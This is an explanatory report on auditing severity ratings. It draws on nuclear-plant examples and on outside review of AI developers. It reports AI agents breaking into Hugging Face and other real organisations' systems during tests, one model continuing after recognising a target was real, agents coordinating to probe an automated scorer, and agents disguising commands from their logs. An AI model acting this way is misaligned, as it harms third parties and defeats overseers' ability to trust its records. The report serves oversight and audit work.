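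The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these warnings. The technical report gives no severity class for any of the warnings, so the closest thing to a published first rating is the advice on 27 June. That advice was a decision about what to do, so staff could in principle have considered the problem serious and still thought it safe to continue.

It is therefore hard to say whether anyone under-classified the June alert in the strict sense, because that judgement requires a stated criterion. OpenAI already had a general procedure for rating the severity of AI safety incidents. But in August it was still developing specific triggers for behaviour such as agents secretly coordinating or getting around a boundary, so the responders may have had no rule that clearly applied.

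The responders also knew less than investigators do now. The agents had gained administrator-level access the day before the June alert, but the report describes responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July. But they did know that agents were using the service to communicate and to get further into the network, which was already well outside the test. It would help to know how many similar alerts OpenAI had already investigated and found harmless.

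The news site Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The May warning lost much of its value because the people who later needed it didn't understand it, which resembles the incomplete summaries at Davis-Besse more than a mistaken rating. OpenAI's staff recognised the July compromise as serious and acted on it, but they fixed the known routes and resumed testing before anyone understood what the agents' cooperation meant.

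### The incidents Anthropic found later

Anthropic's incidents were mostly missed findings. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 records of cyber tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, the earliest in April, in which its models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had not noticed them, so the runs had no initial rating. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either.

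Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional target. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the partner.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
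| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic did not give the incidents severity classes, but it said the first had the most serious impact. Other criteria could change the order. The second incident reached the most systems, and someone worried mainly about the model's judgement could reasonably rank either of the first two highest.

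Anthropic classified the cause of the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. The false statement about internet access supports this, as does the lack of any sign that the models had goals of their own. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic itself said that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. The classification matters because an operational failure calls for better test environments, while an alignment failure calls for changes to the model.

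A later case makes the operational explanation look less complete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured network could not have been the cause.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic rates findings too low, because its review looked for events that nobody had recorded. To measure that, someone would have to re-rate results that a developer had recorded and rated low, without seeing the original ratings. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did this in its review. Until someone does, the incidents can show that developers sometimes overlook or underestimate warnings, but not how often.

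### High ratings as a precaution

Developers also give high ratings before they have proof. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that by 18 August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the early warning does not seem to have been exaggerated.

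A rule like this will often rate models too high. That can be deliberate, and the threshold formula allows it when rating a model too low would do much more harm than rating it too high. If the criteria called for a margin of safety, as OpenAI's governance framework does, such models would not be over-classified.

The Astra warning shows that a developer doesn't always choose the lower class when the evidence is unclear, even when the higher one could delay its own product. The warning came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in. That discovery may have made staff more cautious, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already described the practice in May.

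## How to audit severity ratings from outside

The NRC's rules called for an independent check only of findings above Green, and federal inspectors of nursing homes counted only the deficiencies that states had understated. An outside auditor who wants to know whether ratings tend to be too high or too low has to re-rate both low-rated and high-rated findings and count the errors in each direction. The method is simple but needs records that organisations seldom publish.

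### Why the sample must include low ratings

With only two classes, every under-classified finding is rated low, so a sample of high ratings contains none, however large it is. Take the record of 90 high and 910 low ratings in which all the high ones are correct and ten of the low ones should be high. An auditor who re-rates all 90 high findings will find no errors. The auditor would also find none if 400 of the low ratings should be high, so this audit can't show how many findings are under-classified.

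On a scale with several levels, an auditor misses rating errors in findings below the cut-off. Someone who checks only White, Yellow and Red findings may discover a White that should be Red, but not a Green that should be White. Someone who re-rates only the lowest class can't detect over-classification, so they can't say whether it is more common than under-classification.

### Getting the complete log

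The auditor first needs a list of every finding that reviewers recorded, including those they screened out, withdrew or merged with others. The organisation should provide this list before anyone knows which findings the auditor will examine, so that nobody can tidy up the files on those findings.

Gaps in the numbering may point to missing entries. A better test is to take perhaps 30 faults from a separate record, such as repair orders, and look for them in the log. If ten aren't there, reviewers either missed them or dismissed them without recording them, and re-rating the log won't show how they handled such problems. This would seriously limit an audit of the NRC, whose inspectors don't routinely document minor issues.

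Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down which criteria applied at the time, what will count as an error and how many errors would be too many. *Direct Testimony of George Apostolakis* (1983) criticised an independent check of California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant partly because nobody had set an acceptable error rate. Without one, people can call almost any result satisfactory.

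### How many findings to re-rate

Suppose the auditor draws 30 of the 910 low ratings at random. The sample misses all ten errors only if every one of them is among the 880 findings left out, and the chance of that is

880/910 × 879/909 × … × 871/901 ≈ 0.71

The auditor therefore has about a 29% chance of catching at least one error. A sample of 150 raises this to about 84%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 235 findings, roughly a quarter of the low ratings.

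Catching an error proves that under-classification happens, but not how often. If the auditor finds two errors in a sample of 150, the true number among the 910 could plausibly be anything from two to about 40.

An auditor who finds no errors can use the "rule of three" to put an upper bound on the error rate. If a share p of all the findings is misrated, a sample of n findings will contain no errors with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n is an upper 95% bound on the error rate. For 150 findings without an error, the bound is 2%, or about 18 of the 910. The 910 findings actually contain ten errors, and a sample of 150 would include none of them about 16% of the time. A clean sample of 30 gives little assurance, because the bound is 10%, or 91 findings.

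The rule also holds only if the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound for a clean sample of 150 doubles to 4%.

### Sampling where errors are likely

Auditors can often find more errors by concentrating on low ratings near the threshold. Suppose 180 of the 910 findings were close calls, and the auditor re-rates 120 of those and 30 of the other 730. The table compares this weighted sample with 150 findings drawn at random from all 910.

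| Where the ten errors are | Errors expected in the random sample | Errors expected in the weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Eight among the close calls | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Two among the close calls (an even spread) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| None among the close calls | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Weighting the sample toward close calls helps a great deal if reviewers make most of their errors there. It gains almost nothing if errors are spread evenly, and it makes the audit less likely to find errors if reviewers took great care over close calls and little over the rest. Apostolakis raised the same concern about Diablo Canyon. He had heard that the checkers concentrated on complex designs because they expected more errors there, but managers might have given those designs to their best engineers. The sample would then have under-represented the engineers most likely to make mistakes.

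A finding can also seem clearly low in significance only because of a false assumption, as the acid deposits at Davis-Besse did. A sample of close calls would miss such a finding, so the auditor should always draw some of the sample at random from the remaining low ratings.

The auditor then needs to adjust the results for the uneven sampling. In this example, each close call in the sample represents 1.5 findings, and each of the others represents about 24. If the auditor finds five errors among the close calls and none elsewhere, the estimate for all the low ratings is 7.5 errors, or 0.8%. Dividing five by the sample size of 150 would give 3.3%, about four times too high. But a single error among the other 30 would add about 24 to the estimate, so the auditor should not rely much on the exact figure.

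### Rating the findings again

People re-rating the sample should work from the original evidence, such as photographs and test results, not a summary. They should not see the first rating or any information discovered after it was assigned.

Hiding the first rating takes more than deleting it from the file, because a finding that reviewers rated high usually has a thicker file, with a risk calculation and letters from the plant's owner. The auditor has to cut each file back to what the first reviewer had. It also helps to mix in findings that were originally rated high, because otherwise the re-raters may guess that they are looking for ratings that were too low.

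According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), a rating process is objective if different people reach the same result from the same inputs and assumptions. This is worth testing, but two people could pass the test while sharing a bad assumption. So the auditor can ask a re-rater to rate each finding twice, once with their own assumptions and once with the original analyst's. For the failed backup pump, a re-rater might get Yellow by assuming an exposure time of 30 days, but White using the original analyst's 15. The re-rater and the analyst would then disagree about the exposure time, not about how to apply the scale.

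At least two people should re-rate each finding independently, and the auditor should set a rule in advance for resolving disagreements. For example, a third person who hasn't seen either rating could settle the rating or record that the evidence is too thin to do so. The report should then give a range that allows for the undecided cases, as GAO's figures on under-classified nursing-home deficiencies do.

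The original reviewers and the owner may know facts that are missing from the file, so they should have a chance to reply. They should be able to contest lowered ratings as well as raised ones. If the only replies come from owners who object to higher ratings, the audit will understate under-classification.

### Reporting and correcting the errors

Suppose another organisation also has 910 low ratings and 90 high ones. An auditor re-rates 150 of the low findings and 45 of the high ones, raising two of the low ratings and lowering nine of the high ones. Scaled up to the whole record, these results suggest about 12 under-classified findings and 18 over-classified ones. The unscaled counts make over-classification look more than four times as common as under-classification because the auditor checked half of the high ratings but only about a sixth of the low ones.

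The report should give the numbers of under-classified and over-classified findings separately, because subtracting one from the other would hide most of the errors. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each kind of error. If under-classifying a finding does 20 times as much harm as over-classifying one, the 12 under-classified findings matter far more than the 18 over-classified ones. The auditor should also keep the individual ratings and the reasons for them, which the NRC could not produce for the 17 audits it reported in 2015.

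Once the disagreements are settled, the organisation should correct the record and take whatever action the new class requires. The record should still show the old class, with the date of the change and the reason. If several errors came from the same mistaken assumption, somebody should also look for that assumption in findings outside the sample.

### The design check at Diablo Canyon

In November 1981 the NRC suspended part of the operating licence for Diablo Canyon and required an independent check of its design. *Testimony on Behalf of the Independent Design Verification Program* (Cooper, Cloud et al., 1983) describes how four engineering firms carried out the check, with one of them, Teledyne Engineering Services, in charge. The firms were checking designs, not severity ratings, but they also had to log and classify their findings and decide how far to widen their sample.

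They opened a numbered file for anything that failed to meet a criterion or that they could not yet explain. They opened about 300 files, and many of the items in them turned out not to be errors. They assigned each confirmed error a class. Apostolakis says the class depended on whether the error had taken the plant outside its design criteria or operating limits.

The log in Teledyne Engineering Services' *IDVP Final Report* (1983) illustrates the difference between Class A and Class B errors. Engineers could not tell from the test data whether the emergency diesel generators could take on their electrical loads in the required sequence. The error would be Class B if new tests could settle the question, but Class A if the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had to change the loads or the sequence. The file was marked A/B until the answer was known.

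The log also gives the date of each change of class and a short explanation. File 8057 was about control panels in which safety circuits were too close together.

| Date | Status of file 8057 |
|---|---|
| 25 October 1982 | Opened as an unresolved item |
| 18 November 1982 | Class A/B error |
| 15 March 1983 | Class A error, after PG&E proposed acceptable modifications |
| 24 June 1983 | Closed, after engineers had checked the modifications on site |

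Somebody who saw only the final status would not know that the plant had needed physical changes. Cooper and colleagues themselves warned that people who counted the files could easily overestimate or underestimate their significance. An auditor with the full log could also check whether the changes of class were justified. PG&E's replies could lead to a file being closed. File 9011 was closed this way, and a form in the NRC's records says that additional information from the company showed the item met the criteria.

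The firms also reviewed some of their own early work. Teledyne took charge in March 1982. According to an NRC index entry from that April, it gave priority to reviewing 147 files that another of the firms, Robert L. Cloud Associates, had already opened. This was probably not a blind re-rating, since the reviewers worked from Cloud's files.

Several rules protected the firms' independence. Teledyne reported to the NRC and PG&E separately, and its staff had to complete conflict-of-interest statements. Teledyne Engineering Services' *Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant Independent Design Verification Program Semimonthly Report* (1983) included all the forms Teledyne had issued since the previous month's report. But Teledyne and Cloud had both worked for PG&E on the plant before, and the check left out that earlier work. Leaving it out kept them from reviewing their own work, but it would have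 been better to have another firm check it.

### The argument about sampling

The firms used engineering judgement to choose what to check. Outside the earthquake-related design, they reviewed two sets of safety analyses and examined three systems in depth, including the one that supplies emergency cooling water to the steam generators. When they found a problem that might affect other systems, they checked those systems for it too. They concluded that there was "very little likelihood that any significant undetected errors exist" in the design work they had been asked to verify.

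Apostolakis, a professor of engineering who had worked on risk assessments for several nuclear plants, thought the sample could not support this. The firms had found some errors that they considered random and did not follow up in other systems. He argued that if the three systems were typical, similar errors probably remained in the rest of the plant, and if they were not, the firms had learned almost nothing about the rest. But the NRC's staff had said that rigorous statistical techniques were "largely inappropriate" for this kind of work.

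Experienced engineers who look where they expect trouble will probably find more faults than they would by sampling at random, and Apostolakis agreed that they should use any information about where trouble is likely. But a claim about unexamined work needs either a random sample or a good reason to think that the examined work is typical. The lack of a random sample matters less for the earthquake-related design, because PG&E reviewed essentially all of it again and the firms examined about 200 packages of the new work in detail.

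An auditor of severity ratings can choose some findings by judgement and draw the others at random, but should estimate the error rate only from those drawn at random.

### Other ways to check ratings

Re-rating files is only one way to audit severity classes, and others catch errors that it misses.

| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rating files | Errors in both directions among recorded findings | Unrecorded problems and facts missing from the file | Experts' time |
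| Repeating the inspection | Missed findings as well as wrong ratings | Problems that appeared or disappeared between visits | A second team on site |
| Planted test cases | How often reviewers misrate findings of known severity | The pressures of a real case, if reviewers recognise the test | Writing realistic cases |
| Independent risk calculation | Wrong data, models and assumptions | Weaknesses that risk models don't cover | Specialists and access to plant data |
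| Appeal by a dissenting reviewer | Errors that insiders notice, including faulty criteria | Errors that nobody contests | Little money, but possibly the dissenter's career |

Planting cases takes less work than re-rating real ones, because significant findings are rare among low ratings. Suppose an auditor slips 20 significant findings into the reviewers' normal work and the reviewers rate four of them low. That suggests the reviewers underrate about 20% of such findings, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 44%. To find four errors at the rate in the earlier example, the auditor would have to re-rate hundreds of real low ratings. The auditor also has to plant harmless findings, or reviewers who rated everything high would get a perfect score. Somebody must keep a secret list of the planted cases so that nobody shuts down a facility because of an invented fault.

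An independent calculation takes more work, but at Diablo Canyon it exposed a mistake that a simpler check could have missed. Engineers from Stone & Webster, one of the firms, calculated how high the temperature and pressure would rise in two areas of the plant if a main steam pipe burst. They used their own computer program and the plant's design documents, without referring to the existing calculations by one of PG&E's contractors. Their temperatures and pressures came out higher than the contractor's. When they looked at the contractor's calculations, they found that the input data were unsuitable. They had also found that the contractor's program gave lower temperatures than theirs and could not properly model adjoining rooms.

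If the engineers had repeated the contractor's calculation with the same program and data, they would have got the same wrong answer. PG&E agreed to redo all its calculations of this kind. The original check took six calculations and about 64 drawings to cover a few locations, so an auditor could use this method on only a small share of findings.

When two risk models give different results, the NRC expects its staff to understand the main reason before choosing between them. But the agency has restricted public access to the risk models of individual plants since September 2001, so an outside auditor would usually need the agency's or the plant owner's cooperation to recalculate a finding's colour.

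A dissenting reviewer can sometimes challenge the criteria themselves. *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*, a formal objection to the NRC staff's prevailing view, argued that new information about earthquakes had put the plant outside the conditions its safety analysis covered. Its author wanted the reactors to stay shut until PG&E showed that they could withstand the higher stresses or the NRC granted an exemption. It also warned that other plants might rely on the staff's view as precedent. People who re-rate files under the existing criteria would not raise a problem like this. But dissenters choose which cases to contest, so their appeals can't show how often ratings are wrong.

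The UK nuclear industry has a good-practice guide to the peer review of safety cases. According to the Nuclear Institute's *Peer Review Forum* page, the forum recently updated the guide, and its members also compare review processes and share lessons. A peer reviewer can question both a hazard's class and the argument behind it, which might have helped with the Nimrod. But a review of one safety case doesn't show whether ratings generally lean high or low. The industry could find out by pooling the results and counting how many ratings peer reviewers thought should go up and how many should go down.

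### When the auditor may be wrong

The auditor may be no more accurate than the original reviewers, and when errors are rare, this can make them look much more common than they are. Suppose an auditor gets 5% of findings wrong in each direction. At the true rate of 1.1%, a random sample of 150 of the 910 low ratings should contain one or two under-classified findings and about 148 correct ones. The auditor will wrongly raise about seven of the correct ones, and so would report about nine under-classified findings, or 6% of the sample.

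A second person can remove most of these false alarms by re-rating the nine files without knowing the first results, ideally with other files mixed in. If that person also makes mistakes 5% of the time, independently of the first person, only about two of the nine will still look under-classified, and both probably are. The auditor should also test the re-raters on findings whose significance is already clear, for example from a later test of the equipment. If they do no better than the original reviewers, the audit can still measure noise but not bias.

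But two re-raters from the same profession may not make independent mistakes. Apostolakis and three colleagues found from one nuclear plant's records that certain components had failed substantially more often than experts predicted. Experts who share that optimism would not correct each other's ratings. An industry-wide guide to peer review makes reviews more consistent, but it could also spread a mistake among reviewers.

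Auditors can reduce this risk by relying on failure records and test results where they exist, and by including people from outside the industry. Using a different method can also help, as the second computer program did at Diablo Canyon. Some shared assumptions will remain, so the audit report should list the important ones that nobody tested.

### Keeping reviewers from rating everything high

Reviewers who know that an auditor will check their low ratings may start to give high ones to be safe. Checking high ratings as well helps, but the two checks must be balanced. If the auditor re-rates a sixth of the low findings and half of the high ones, a mistaken high rating is three times as likely to be caught as a mistaken low one. If both mistakes bring the same reprimand, reviewers then have a reason to rate doubtful findings low. One solution is to use the results to improve the criteria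 and training rather than to punish individuals.

The auditor can also check whether defensive ratings have become a problem. Suppose that before the audits began, reviewers correctly rated 90 of 1,000 findings high. A year later they rate 180 of 1,000 similar findings high. If re-raters uphold nearly all 180, reviewers are probably recognising significant findings that they used to underrate. If the re-raters lower half of them, only 90 high ratings are correct, as before, so the whole increase is over-classification.

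## Outside review of AI developers' ratings

No outside reviewer seems to have published a blind re-rating of findings that an AI developer rated low. Outsiders have reviewed developers' overall risk ratings, investigated one major incident and run their own tests. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them more access. How well these arrangements can detect findings that were rated too low depends on who chooses and pays the reviewers, whether they see the low-rated findings, whether they may change or publish a rating, and what happens when they disagree with the developer.

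### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that argue for a rating of the overall risk from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that two Claude models would act on their own in ways that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a badly behaved model (METR, 2026).

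A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research was very low. METR judged five claims in the argument separately. It agreed with four, including the overall rating, but was uncertain about the fifth, that the risk must be low because the model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI systems that ran all the experiments could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the direction.

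METR also rated the severity of its own criticisms. A "significant" issue added real uncertainty but did not change the report's conclusion, while a "critical" one probably would have. METR listed four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones. But it says it might have rated some of them critical if it had only had the information Anthropic gave it. METR also had its own test results, and it knew that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science.

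METR (2026) thought the rating was right but poorly supported, and says it would probably have disagreed with the rating had it seen only the evidence in the report. An auditor of the original decision would have to ignore the evidence from months of public use, because it did not exist when Anthropic chose the rating.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen it, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" would not show that the chance was very low.

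Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The follow-up could lower the five high answers but could not raise any of the other 11. METR called it a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have tested for bias by also questioning a few of the 11.

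METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which made the report's summary inaccurate. It wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the summary. The disagreement therefore affected how Anthropic described its evidence, but not the rating.

Anthropic could veto METR's review under the terms of the pilot, but it did not veto or redact anything. METR re-rated a conclusion about a whole model and commented on the survey behind it. METR did not work from a log of individual findings, so its agreement is little evidence of how Anthropic's staff rate individual findings.

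METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covered four developers, none of which had the right to approve it. Even so, METR said it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but that they did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

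The investigators changed the public understanding of the incident. They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others. The disguises were small in scale, and they don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement that no attempt to alter records affected the final logs, because a log can accurately record a disguised command. But unlike someone rating a pump failure, anyone who re-rates a model's behaviour from transcripts must allow for the possibility that the model has tampered with the evidence.

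The outside reviewers did not re-rate OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so there was no independent assessment of whether staff had underrated them. OpenAI set the scope of the review, which excluded its own investigation process and its planned corrections. The period in scope began on 26 June and so included the June alert after which staff let the test continue, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

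The terms of publication also left OpenAI with considerable influence. It could redact anything that was not public, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say some of their decisions were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Their account shows that reviewers who take no fee can still depend on a developer's goodwill.

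However, OpenAI responded well to criticism of its data. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the datasets and noted that some material was missing.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

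### Tests by a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it relies on developers to provide models before release. It runs its own tests instead of reviewing the developer's ratings. In one test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, a new finding that Anthropic had not already rated.

Such tests can show that a developer has underestimated a model, but not how many of the developer's recorded findings belong in a higher class, because the testers do not normally review those findings. The same is true of testing by the outside laboratories that have had access to early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI describes their work as open-ended testing using their own methods.

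### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Apollo Research, one of the organisations hoping to do this work, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

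Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Both companies said in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks money from a shared pool or a government would be better. The pollution audits in Gujarat give that view some support, although the trial couldn't show that central payment alone would have worked.

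The right to publish was harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval of whole reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in which it gave up the veto, and in November OpenAI announced its first four evaluators. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

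| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
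| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| If they disagree about a redaction | METR can question it publicly | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators. Evaluators other than METR start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

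Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe most of the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI. One of Apollo's four claims is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A single record of a real attempt that staff had dismissed would disprove this claim, so Apollo has good reason to look at low-rated alerts. Apollo would learn whether the claim was false, but not how often OpenAI's staff underrate alerts.

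METR's assessment at OpenAI is perhaps the closest to an audit of ratings. It will examine bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within that run and will have the monitoring records. METR could in principle use those records to draw a random sample of low-rated alerts and re-rate them blind, but neither organisation has said that METR will do this. Another evaluator, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. That may reveal missed findings, but it checks the tests rather than the ratings.

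Auditors of severity ratings also need to ask staff why they gave a finding a low rating. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had lowered an alert's rating, and no document showed this, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

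Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

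Staff may also be wary of talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the dispute may hesitate to tell an evaluator that a colleague underrated a finding.

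### The White House accord and the new laws

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

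An auditor could do this without re-rating anything. A monitor may detect every suspicious action and pass each one to the right team, but the team may still rate half of them too low. The signatories could also ask auditors to check the ratings, but that wording doesn't require them to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. If the auditor and the company disagree, the auditor can report to a committee of the company's board, which is supposed to ensure that problems get fixed. This lets the auditor go beyond the managers whose ratings are in question, though still within the company.

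Laws can make audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits could measure under-classification if auditors may draw samples from a developer's complete log, but an audit of whether the company follows its written safety policy might not examine the ratings. AB 1405, a California bill, provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can help the public identify auditors with conflicts of interest, but it can't give auditors access to a developer's files.

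The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer neither chooses the reviewer nor decides whether the review happens. However, the Commission would have to know which records to ask for, and the rules may not cover a model that a developer keeps for internal research.

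### Twelve serious findings out of 400

Suppose a developer logs 400 evaluation findings in a year and reports 12 of them as serious. An auditor who sees only those 12 can check whether any were over-classified, but can't tell how many of the other 388 should also have been reported as serious. The 3% reporting rate doesn't help, because it could result from either well-behaved models or lenient reviewers.

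Suppose the auditor also draws 80 of the 388 at random and mixes them with the 12 for a blind re-rating. The re-raters rate ten of the 12 and four of the 80 as serious. At a rate of four in 80, about 19 of the 388 would be serious, so the log would contain about 29 serious findings. The developer reported only ten of these, or roughly a third.

With such a small sample, the number of under-classified findings could plausibly be from about seven to 45. Even seven is more than the two over-classified ones, so the auditor would have reasonable evidence that this developer's ratings tend to be too low.

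That conclusion holds only if the re-raters are accurate. If they wrongly raised 5% of harmless findings, that alone could produce the four high ratings, so other people need to re-rate those four blind. Even if the re-raters had found nothing serious among the 80, about a dozen serious findings could still remain among the other 308, as many as the developer originally reported.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Studying the break-in more closely won't show whether the other 79 deserve that description, but a blind re-rating of all 80 could help.

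### What is harder than in engineering

An NRC analyst can often estimate how much a failed pump adds to the risk of an accident. There is no agreed way to make such an estimate for a model that hides a mistake from its user. METR and Anthropic could agree that one risk was "very low" without agreeing on a number. Re-raters will therefore probably disagree with each other more than nuclear analysts do. It may help if they answer factual questions, such as whether the model reached a system outside the test, before choosing a class.

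AI developers keep changing their models, whereas a faulty pump can be kept and retested later. Test results also depend on what OpenAI calls the harness, the setup that determines how a model uses tools and keeps track of its work. If an auditor repeats a test with a new version or a different harness and gets a worse result, the first rating may still have been correct for the system it described. Developers would need to keep the original model, harness and transcripts for as long as an auditor might need them. Reviews can also lag behind new models. METR published its review of the research-automation risk in May 2026, but its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

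Some of the evidence is too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish. It may be impossible to show publicly that a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen without repeating some of the advice. Embedded evaluators can read such evidence, but everyone else has to trust the evaluators. Commercial secrets cause more disputes than dangerous information does, because a reviewer may need details of how a company trained a model to judge its risk.

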